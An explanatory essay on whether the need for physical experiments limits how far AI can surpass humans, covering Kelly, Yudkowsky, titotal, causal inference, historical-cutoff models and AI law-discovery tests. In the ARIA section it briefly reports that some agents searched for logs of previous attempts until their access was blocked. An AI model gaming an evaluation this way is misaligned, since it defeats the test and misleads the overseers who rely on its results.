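# Do Physical Experiments Limit How Far AI Can Surpass Humans?

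## What is the claim, and who has made it?

The experimental bottleneck is the limit on progress set by the number, cost and duration of the experiments a project needs. It comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because some researchers expect superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some also expect an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. In the boldest forecasts, new medicines and machines follow within days or months because such an AI could work them out by reasoning alone. Sceptics answer that learning how a cell ages, for example, requires experiments, and that greater intelligence does not make cells age faster.

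### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the argument a name in September 2008 in *Thinkism* (2008), a short essay on his blog, The Technium. The essay argues against the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. Kelly responds to a story he quotes from people who expect the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. In that story, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds better machines. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the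 next day.

Kelly argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, or review every past nuclear experiment and produce working fusion in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, which smashes particles together so that physicists can study the debris. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data", he writes. He adds that experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time, at least days and often months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

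These examples do not all support the same claim. The collider example concerns data that do not exist until someone builds the instrument. The fusion example includes the words "in a day", so it concerns speed, and a reader could accept it and still expect an AI to have fusion working in five years. Kelly shifts between "cannot" and "cannot quickly" without noting the change, and the same shift occurs in much of the later argument.

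He sees nothing in physics or in the human mind that rules out a machine smarter than people. He has "no doubt" that such a machine would accelerate science, and he expects it to ask questions no human would ask. But he denies that it would produce results instantly.

Kelly restated the case nine years later in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), which first ran in the online magazine Backchannel. Four of its five points concern the nature of intelligence (that it has no single scale, for instance), and only the fifth returns to thinkism. That point repeats the old examples and adds two arguments, one of them about simulation. Kelly argues that a computer model of a cell can run faster than the cell only because it leaves something out, and that a model that left nothing out would run slower than the cell. People must therefore still check the model against its subject, at the subject's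 own pace. This is fair up to a point, but an astronomer's model of an orbit leaves out nearly everything about a planet and still predicts where the planet will be in a century. A reader of Kelly's later repost of *Thinkism* made a related objection, that when scientists experiment on a good digital model, they are doing a kind of thinking.

Kelly's other new argument is that a smart machine could not invent a smarter one by thinking alone, because inventing new kinds of minds has so far taken experiments, data, and trial and error as well as intelligence. He admits that he could be wrong, and puts the chance of "some kind of AI singularity" above zero but very low.

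### What an experiment adds to observation

The argument depends on the difference between observation and experiment, which working scientists take for granted. Observation records what happens anyway, whereas an experiment involves an intervention, in which someone changes one thing on purpose to see what follows. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a person who had only watched barometers and weather might wonder whether the needle causes the rain. More watching of the same kind would show the same pattern. The person could settle the question in an afternoon by pushing the needle down by hand on a sunny day and seeing whether it rains.

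Experiments also create conditions that rarely occur naturally where anyone can observe them. In the double-slit experiment, physicists send light through two narrow openings and find that it behaves both as a wave and as a stream of particles, which nobody notices in everyday life. Colliders also create such conditions, at far greater expense. Observation can be enough to learn what something looks like. A telescope shows the surface of the Moon, and a microscope shows that living tissue consists of cells. But biologists needed enormous numbers of experiments to work out how a cell turns food into energy.

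So an experiment can supply information that a given set of records lacks. Whether the records contain the answer to a particular question, and whether a better reasoner would have found it there, must be settled case by case.

### Four claims that travel together

People who invoke the experimental bottleneck usually make one or more of four claims. These claims need separate names because they rest on different evidence and lead to different conclusions.

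The missing-data claim holds that reasoning over existing data cannot yield the knowledge people still lack. Kelly's remark about reading all the literature is a pure example. Hardly anyone disputes the weak version of the claim, that some facts are absent from every existing record, such as the result of a collision at an energy no machine has reached. But people disagree widely about how much is absent. In the same year as Kelly's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could arrive at deep physics from a few frames of webcam video.

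The waiting claim holds that experiments take time that thought cannot shorten. Suppose a treatment for ageing needs twenty experiments on mice, each six months long and designed using the results of the one before. The work then takes at least ten years, however fast anyone thinks between experiments. A human team would need the same ten years plus its own thinking time, so a faster-thinking AI would still finish sooner, but the wait limits how much faster it can be. The claim therefore supports the view that experiments slow AI's progress, but it doesn't show that they stop that progress permanently.

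Kelly draws both conclusions in *Thinkism*. In the first sentence, he tells readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime. This claims a delay of some decades and might be right. In the last paragraph, he describes the Singularity as an illusion that will always retreat, but the time that experiments take is not enough to establish that. Even the claim of a delay needs an estimate of how many experiments are required and to what extent they must be done in sequence, and Kelly does not offer one.

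The inexperience claim is that AI has no contact with the world and so lacks an understanding that people get from living in it. Kelly comes near this when he writes that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world", and that without prototypes and failures "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". But he is mostly writing about getting results. People who make the inexperience claim go further and say that a system trained on text does not really know what it is talking about.

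To judge that, it helps to know how developers make the current models. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and a huge collection of text. The network reads part of a passage and predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). A training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the values slightly to make that word more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the network can continue text well on almost any subject, which requires having absorbed a great many facts. Up to this point it has learned only by observation, from records of what people saw, did and wrote down.

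Developers then train the model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at tasks, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a person who compares two answers, or a second model trained to predict such a person's preferences. For mathematics and programming it is often a verifier, a program that checks answers automatically, such as a proof checker or a software test. In longer exercises the model issues a command, reads what the computer returns, and tries something else. This is intervention in the ordinary sense, because the model acts and sees the result. But it acts mostly on software, and nothing in a software test resembles a contaminated cell culture. The claim that models lack experience is therefore too simple as people usually put it, and more plausible for laboratory work than for code.

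The refusal claim is that people control the experiments and could decline to run them. Kelly does not make this claim in either essay, but it would apply to the story he attacks, in which the AI has to email its orders to laboratories that people run and a courier has to bring the goods. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning it cannot proceed without permission or action from a person or institution. Refusal could also turn a delay into a stop, because the experiment would never be run.

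But the refusal claim applies only where the AI needs people. People can't withhold an answer that is already in published data, and they can't refuse to run a test that the AI can run itself, whether on a computer or in an automated laboratory (one in which machines carry out experiments chosen by software). The refusal claim therefore depends on the missing-data claim and on a further premise that people control the equipment. They may be able to keep control of a particle accelerator but not of a rented server.

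### Beyond humans at what?

"Far beyond humans" can also mean several things, and the bottleneck bears on them very unevenly.

Surpassing humans may mean doing better at formal and digital skills, such as proving theorems, writing software or playing games. A verifier can often check an attempt at these within seconds, and no physical experiment is needed. Kelly accepts that AI can be superhuman at particular skills of this sort. In 2017 he noted that machines already exceeded people in certain dimensions, and called the pocket calculator a genius in mathematics. He doubted that one machine would exceed people in every dimension.

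It may mean the ability to build better AI systems. As Kelly argued, this work needs experiments. Researchers have an idea, train a model with it, and measure whether the model improved. These experiments run on computers and use processors, electricity and time. A bottleneck here would be a shortage of computing power, which would take different amounts of money and time to fix than a shortage of laboratory mice.

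It may also mean new physical technology, such as drugs, reactors, materials, or the self-assembling machine of the courier story. Nearly all of Kelly's examples are of this kind, and this is where they are strongest, but it is a mistake to apply them to mathematics or programming. An AI could surpass every living mathematician and programmer while its first drug was still in a clinical trial. Experiments would not have held it to human level in mathematics, but its mathematical ability would not prove that medicine would follow in a week.

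### An early reply

The essay *Think Twice* (2013) is the most detailed early answer to Kelly. It grants that experiments are "certainly necessary" for scientific progress and that people or machines must test models against reality, but it disputes how much data a conclusion requires and how fast an experimenter can collect it.

The essay's argument about data draws on history. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC with some thirty interlocking bronze gears, displayed the positions of the Sun, the Moon and the planets, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone built something of similar complexity. These cases show that people can leave usable knowledge idle for centuries, which counts against Kelly's suggestion that thinking may be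 only a small part of science. They are weaker evidence that science can do without experiments, because a Roman who had thought of the balloon would still have had to build and test one.

As a second piece of evidence, *Think Twice* cites a study in which half the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon from an image of six by seven pixels, which it estimates at about 168 bits of information. It concludes that a well-adapted mind can draw a correct conclusion from far less data than one would guess. But the respondents had seen pictures of Napoleon before, so they only had to match the image to a face they remembered. A scientist facing an unknown mechanism in a cell has no such set of remembered candidates. An AI that has read all of biology may have some of them, and this is perhaps the most that the example can support.

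*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimental work: run each experiment faster, get more out of it, run many at once, and choose better ones. Running many at once was already routine in drug research, and the essay describes a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical tests together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. Shrinking the apparatus helps in a similar way, for example by replacing a weight dropped from a tower with a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. These methods shorten a project that needs many tests but do little for one that needs a slow test, because 1,536 simultaneous trials of a drug that takes a month to act still take a month.

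Choosing better experiments could matter more. The essay supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but gives no example. It argues more concretely that doctors might be able to cure ageing without the full understanding of the cell that Kelly assumes they need. They might only have to repair damage faster than it builds up, which could be a smaller problem with fewer unknowns. Even so, somebody would have to follow patients for years to show that such a repair lengthens human life.

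The essay also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years. It estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than in a similar period before the war. The essay calls this figure subjective, and work on radar and jet engines had begun before the war. Still, more money and more researchers did speed up innovation without any change in the laws of nature, and an AI that could copy itself could supply the researchers. A threefold or fourfold gain is large, but it falls far short of what the courier story describes.

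*Think Twice* also imagines a mind that runs ten million times faster than a human one. To such a mind, a cell culture that needs one day to grow would seem to take about 27,000 years, which supports Kelly's argument. *Think Twice* answers that the mind would add each tested fact to its simulations and run them at full speed, so it would have to wait only for what it could not yet simulate. Neither Kelly nor his critic could say how much in biology or medicine it would be unable to simulate.

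Kelly's 2017 restatement drew further replies. One of them, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found his case unconvincing. In 2025, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered the same objection by arguing that a smart enough reasoner can sometimes manage with the data it already has. By 2026, both sides could cite the track record of AI systems in real research.

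## How much can be learned from observations already made?

The boldest reply to the missing-data claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that also makes an argument. Yudkowsky imagines an ideal reasoner that sees the world only through a webcam, and writes that it would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time and falling objects follow the bend. Yudkowsky claims only that the theory would by then be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Isaac Newton's older law, in which masses pull on one another across empty space. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

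### Why so little data might be enough

In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and people see stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers form a message of 4,194,304 bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no, here bright or dim) that make up one picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, then a third. By the second, physicists have worked out that the pictures show objects in a space of five dimensions, and by the third they have a fair theory of how the objects move. To guard against fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224. Much later, the senders, who are slower and less intelligent than the humans, believe they are still teaching humanity the word for "rock".

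Yudkowsky wants the reader to see that people could be to a fast AI what the senders are to humanity. His argument has two premises. The first is that the laws of physics are simple. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, so a good enough mathematician could have the equations ready before seeing any apple. The second is that people use only a small fraction of the information that reaches them. In theory, one more bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly chosen bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and an uncompressed frame from an ordinary high-definition webcam contains about 50 million bits.

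Yudkowsky's benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. No real machine can carry it out, and he uses it only to show how far people fall short of the limit. He also states that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. Most of those 50 million bits describe the apple's skin, the lighting and the camera's electronic noise. The argument depends on how many of them carry information about gravity.

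### What another frame adds

An ideal reasoner would weigh each frame by Bayes' theorem. For two hypotheses H and K and new data D, the theorem gives

P(H|D) / P(K|D) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(D|H) / P(D|K)]

The left side is the odds of H against K after seeing the data. These equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as probable the data were under H as under K.

Suppose an observer takes three explanations of the falling apple seriously. In the first, the apple moves at a steady speed. In the second, it accelerates because a large mass below attracts it. In the third, it floats freely inside a rocket, and the floor accelerates up to meet it. Say that a new frame fits the pattern of constant acceleration with probability 0.9 under either of the last two, and with probability 0.3 under the first, since a blurred image might happen to look that way. If every frame does fit the pattern,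 the probabilities change like this:

| Frames that fit | Steady speed | Attracting mass | Accelerating rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

The first frame lowers the probability of the steady-speed hypothesis by 25 percentage points, while the fifth lowers it by less than one. The other two hypotheses would remain equally probable even after a million frames, because each frame is as likely under one as under the other and so doesn't change the odds between them. Real video would provide less evidence than the table shows, because the table treats the frames as independent, whereas real frames share errors such as those caused by a flaw in the lens.

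### A physicist does the sums

Fifteen years after the story, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long reply. He grants that the first few images would teach a blank mind an enormous amount, perhaps including that objects exist and that space has three dimensions. He then asks what frame 2,001 adds to the first 2,000. He argues that more data help only if they are the right data, and gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera, which records hardly more than a toy one when its lens cap is on.

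Next, titotal argues that falling apples look like evidence against Newton's law that all masses attract each other, because two apples dropped side by side fall straight down without drifting together. To show why, he calculates the attraction between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. Newton's formula, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives a force of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. He gives 2 × 10⁻¹², less than a tenth of that, apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass.

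The correction doesn't change his conclusion. An apple falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, during which each apple would move about 3 × 10⁻¹² metres towards the other, a small fraction of the width of an atom. If the webcam's view is a metre wide, one pixel covers about half a millimetre, nearly two hundred million times that distance. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the gravitational pull between the apples. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not help, because air flowing around two neighbouring apples could also draw them together slightly.

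titotal uses Henry Cavendish's experiment in the 1790s to show what it took to measure the attraction between objects in a room. Cavendish hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, set lead balls of about 160 kilograms close by, and measured how far the rod turned. He needed an arrangement that nobody would film by chance, with heavy balls to make the force larger, a suspension that took the Earth's downward pull out of the measurement, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

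Even a reasoner that thought of universal attraction would have little reason to prefer it to simpler explanations, such as the rocket or a floor that pulls on everything equally. It would have to suppose that an object out of view was about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. It would also have no evidence that the force weakens with the square of the distance, since gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

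General relativity is even harder to infer, because in an ordinary room its predictions match Newton's almost exactly. The classic difference is in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. titotal puts the discrepancy at 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which was the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The accepted figure is now 43. General relativity predicts an extra rotation of 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians per orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e is its eccentricity (how stretched it is). For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 over the roughly 415 orbits it completes in a century. Astronomers needed telescopes and generations of records to find an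 effect that small.

At the end, titotal reveals that his example pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. A reasoner that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

### Having an idea and having grounds for it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. titotal takes the passage to mean that three frames of an apple would give general relativity a decently high probability. He dismisses the weaker reading, in which the reasoner only writes down the equations among many others, because a monkey at a typewriter could do that. Yudkowsky's wording falls between the two. A mind that knew all of mathematics might well list curved space among the possibilities. But correcting a satellite's clock for relativity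 requires knowing that the theory is true, and the frames would not show that. The reasoner could still use the list to decide which measurements to ask for.

Readers challenged titotal's use of the word "simpler". One argued that there is no natural reason to treat Newton's law as the default, because the equations of general relativity are short in the language of curved geometry and look complicated only to people who learned flat geometry first. This reader judged a theory's simplicity by how simply it can be stated, even if it is hard to compute. titotal conceded that general relativity was arguably the simplest theory for somebody who knew what Einstein knew, including electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but he didn't think the same was true for a mind that had seen three frames. The reader declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

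Another reader guessed that the basic laws would fit into less than a kilobyte, while images supply megabytes. The best answer came from a third reader, who pointed out that a hypothesis also has to explain the picture. Specifying that there is a camera, a planet of a certain size and a fruit takes far more bits than stating the law of gravity. An ideal reasoner might therefore settle on odd laws that produce the picture more directly.

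*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that any set of data supports only a limited amount of inference. If he says he has three siblings and gives the sex of two, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. Even when the data contain the answer, finding it may take too many steps, which is why encryption works. He also doubts that a superintelligence with no knowledge could exist, because a good learner relies on concepts it already has, and those must have come from somewhere.

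An AI that has read the physics literature starts with everything Cavendish and his successors found, so the blank mind at the webcam seems a poor guide to real AI. titotal also says that no real system would have as little information as the one in the thought experiment. His arithmetic refutes the literal claim about apples, but it doesn't show how much remains undiscovered in the records people have already collected.

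### When two theories fit all the records

Some questions stay open however much data has been recorded, because the data fit several theories equally well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. The rocket and the attracting mass are one example. In another kind, common in medicine and biology, the theories differ on what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematics for these cases.

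Take a gene that can be on or off in a cell, and a protein whose level can be high or low. A biologist examines a very large number of cells and finds the following:

| | Protein high | Protein low |
|---|---|---|
| Gene on | 40% | 10% |
| Gene off | 10% | 40% |

In one model, the gene controls the protein. Half of all cells have the gene on, and the protein is high in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest. In the other model, the protein controls the gene. Half of all cells have a high protein level, and the gene is on in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest. Both models produce the table above, so each observed cell is equally probable under either one. By Bayes' theorem, examining a billion more cells would not change the odds between the models.

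An intervention can distinguish the two models. Pearl writes do(gene on) for forcing the gene on, as opposed to observing that it is on. Forcing it on in every cell raises the share of cells with high protein from 50% to 80% if the gene controls the protein, but leaves the share at 50% if the protein controls the gene. A drug meant to lower the protein by blocking the gene would therefore work only if the gene controls the protein.

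If the share stayed at 50%, a third model would still be possible, in which a hidden factor controls both the gene and the protein. To rule that out, the biologist would have to raise the protein level and see whether the gene responded. More intelligence could help to choose the two experiments, but it could not replace them if this table were the only data.

Real records often contain information that the example leaves out. The gene may switch on an hour before the protein rises, or an inherited mutation may have disabled the gene in some people, which is rather like an unplanned experiment. Pearl and others have shown that, under certain assumptions, patterns among three or more variables can sometimes reveal which variable causes which. The scientific literature also reports many experiments, and an AI that reads it doesn't have to repeat them.

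### Einstein and Swanson

Einstein's work on gravity is the best-known case of someone learning more from existing results than anyone else had. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues stress that he started from principles and looked for evidence afterwards, rather than building general relativity from data about Mercury. One of these principles makes the tie in the apple table a clue. Einstein proposed that no experiment of any kind inside a small closed room could tell whether the room was standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space.

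But experiments supported the principle. It requires all materials to fall at the same rate, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in twenty million. The special theory of relativity, which Einstein was extending, drew on a century of work on light and electricity. Mercury also played a larger part than it does in the simplified account. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated its orbit from an early draft of the theory and got a shift of 18 arcseconds per century, far too little, but in November 1915 the final version gave 43, which matched observations.

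So the evidence that first supported general relativity was already in print, and only the theory was missing. A faster or better reasoner with access to the same publications might have finished sooner than Einstein, who worked on the problem for about eight years. But to test the theory's prediction that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, astronomers had to photograph stars close to the Sun during a total eclipse, and they first managed a usable test in 1919.

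A more modest example may be closer to what an AI could do in bulk. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. One set of medical papers reported that patients' blood tended to be thick, that the cells that form clots stuck together too readily, and that blood vessels narrowed too much. Another set reported that fish oil counteracted all three. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and Swanson found nobody who had combined their findings. He proposed that fish oil might help these patients.

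Swanson's suggestion was new and specific, and he reached it by reading, without doing any laboratory work. But only tests in patients could show for whom it held. In a small controlled trial published in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the condition but not in those whose attacks came from another disease.

Nobody knows how many such links remain to be found. Einstein and Swanson are famous because they succeeded, and no one has counted the plausible connections between literatures that turned out to be false.

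### Models trained on old text

Researchers could measure how much can be learned from existing data by training a language model only on text from before a discovery and testing whether it can make the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested doing this for general relativity with text up to 1911. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version that tests whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

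Michael Hla tried something like this in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a base model, GPT-1900, on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900, and then on physics texts. He then used trial-and-error training to make it reason about results that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on his physics evaluation and says a later version does best.

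The score is hard to interpret. Someone who knew the later physics chose the puzzles for the model, whereas physicists in 1900 had to decide which of many unexplained results mattered. The model was also small and trained on very little text by current standards, so a failure would not show that the answer was missing from the old texts.

*Introducing talkie* presents a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, nearly twelve times as much text as GPT-1900 had. Its training text is too recent for a test on relativity, but researchers could test it on the neutron, which James Chadwick identified in 1932.

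Any such test fails if modern knowledge has leaked into the training text, for instance through a recent preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the TypewriterLM paper, checked for this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measured how badly each model predicted the words in a description of each event, given with its year, and also asked questions about the events. The historical models' predictions got worse around their cutoff dates and stayed worse for later events, as they should if the cutoffs mostly held. The check has gaps. A modern AI model chose the events and scored the answers, and a correct answer about an early event could still come from a modern account of it. A leaked paragraph on curved space could also ruin the experiment on Einstein, but would hardly show up in a test about wars and elections.

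### From orbits to forces

A second kind of test starts from numbers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the law behind them. They had in mind Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton, who explained the ellipses by a force that also explained much else.

The researchers simulated many solar systems and recorded each planet's position at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position, and its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Then they used a small number of examples of the force on a planet to train it to predict the rest. Its force predictions were poor, though a few examples should have been enough for a network that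 had learned Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these predictions, they got a nonsensical one, and it was different for each slice of the data.

Their general method, which they call an inductive bias probe, is easiest to explain with their tests on the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers repeatedly retrained a network on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the position. They then checked whether it treated sequences leading to the same position alike and sequences leading to different positions differently. The networks tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. That was enough to predict legal moves, which the networks were originally trained to do, but it misses much of what matters on the board.

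The orbit result shows that a network can predict accurately without finding the underlying law, but it doesn't show that the law was missing from the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *From Kepler to Newton* and got a transformer to find Newtonian forces by changing three things about how it learned.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels. At the start of training, it treated neighbouring labels as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned how the labels were arranged in space. Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up as it predicted one step after another, so they added noise to the training data to make the network more robust. With these two changes, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

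The third change was to let it see only the most recent positions. Newton's law needs no more than that. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network with a long record of the orbit could simply continue the curve. With the record cut short it could no longer do so, and it developed an internal representation of the force. More data had not done this for the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, on 20 billion tokens.

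But Liu and colleagues knew what they were looking for. The assumption that only the recent past matters is a large part of Newton's discovery. In an earlier success using real observations, Pablo Lemos and colleagues reported in 2022 that a neural network trained on 30 years of solar-system data, together with a program that searches for formulas, had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. They had also built in assumptions, namely Newton's second and third laws of motion. In each case the data were sufficient once somebody had supplied the right assumptions, and an AI facing an unsolved problem would have to find those itself.

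### Worlds with invented laws

Known laws are an awkward test of whether an AI can discover laws, because a modern AI has read about them. Shalyt and colleagues propose giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether they can invent simple theories of them. They did not run this test, but they explain how it could help identify what limits discovery. If an AI succeeded in artificial worlds and rediscovered old theories from old data, yet produced nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle might be the remaining problems, whose laws might be too complex or impossible to test with any feasible experiment. Shalyt and colleagues also warn that the compact laws of fundamental physics may be a special case, and that much of chemistry and biology may have no elegant theory. If so, Yudkowsky's premise about simple laws is of little help in understanding the cell,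 even before considering the computation needed to work out what the laws imply.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, had already run a test of this type. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for cause and effect, chemistry, ecology, genetics and physics. Each world had about five rules unlike those on Earth, and ARIA kept the details secret to keep them out of training data. ARIA tested a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model take roles such as theorist and technician. In each world, Albert had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

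OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five. ARIA scored generously, counting the best of three attempts in each world and deducting nothing for false rules. In early runs, some agents searched for the logs of previous attempts, and ARIA had to block their access.

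Albert could intervene, so the test does not show what a system could learn by observation alone. Its experiments were also simulated, so it did not have to wait months for results, as a real ecologist would. But every model had the same instruments and time limit, and the newer models found considerably more of the laws than those released a year or so earlier, so the better reasoners learned more from the same access to experiments.

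## Can calculation and simulation replace experiments?

An AI that can read the internet doesn't have to infer the laws of physics from observations, because it can look them up. Physicists have had the equations for the electrons and atomic nuclei that make up ordinary matter since the 1920s. Some people conclude that a good enough mind could calculate everything else without experiments. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were much too complicated to solve.

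### Why nobody solves the equations exactly

Dirac was referring to Schrödinger's equation, which in its shortest form is

Ĥψ = Eψ

Here E is the energy, Ĥ is a set of mathematical operations that account for the particles' motion and the electrical forces between them, and ψ is the wavefunction, which contains everything quantum theory can predict about the electrons. For a single electron, a computer could store one number for each point on a grid with K points along each of the three dimensions of space, or K³ numbers. With ten points per dimension, that is 1,000 numbers.

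But electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The computer needs a number for every combination of positions. Two electrons require a million numbers, and each further electron multiplies the total by another thousand. For N electrons,

numbers to store = K^(3N)

The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even on this very coarse grid, describing its wavefunction takes 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). A program can save space by using the fact that electrons are interchangeable, but it would still have to store about 10^62 numbers, and it would have to calculate them too.

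This is a more exact form of Kelly's point that a model that left nothing out would run slower than the thing it modelled. However intelligent an AI was, it could not store 10^62 numbers. But that many are needed only if the wavefunction could take any form, and the wavefunctions of real materials have regularities that a good approximation can exploit. The useful question is therefore how accurate an approximation can be with a feasible amount of computation.

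### What accuracy costs

titotal, the physicist who did the sums on the falling apples, works on such approximations and uses one of his field's standard problems as an example. In many materials there is a range of energies that electrons cannot have, which physicists call the band gap. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long a computer would need to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%.

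The usual method, density functional theory, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space. On the coarse grid, that means 1,000 numbers instead of 10^84. In principle the density is enough to determine the lowest energy of the electrons, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, so physicists have to approximate it. The simplest version treats the electrons near each point as an even soup, and its cost grows roughly as N³. A more accurate method, called GW, calculates in more detail how electrons respond to each other, and its cost grows roughly as N⁴. titotal supposes that the cheaper method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine:

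| Electrons | Cheaper method (N³) | More accurate method (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

He ignores constant factors, so the table shows how computing time grows but not how long a real calculation would take. With the N⁴ method, even a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

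The extra computation makes the results much more accurate. The faster method often gives a band gap half the true size or less. In a 2006 comparison that titotal reproduces, the fullest version of GW came much closer, but it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, which has one of the simplest crystal structures. He concludes that no existing method could guarantee a result within 1%, however long it ran.

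Such calculations are still useful. Researchers looking for a new material may have thousands of candidates, many of which nobody has made. They can discard most of them with a rough calculation, apply a slower one to the rest, and make only the last few in the laboratory. This removes nearly all the experiments, but researchers still need the remaining few to find out whether a material works.

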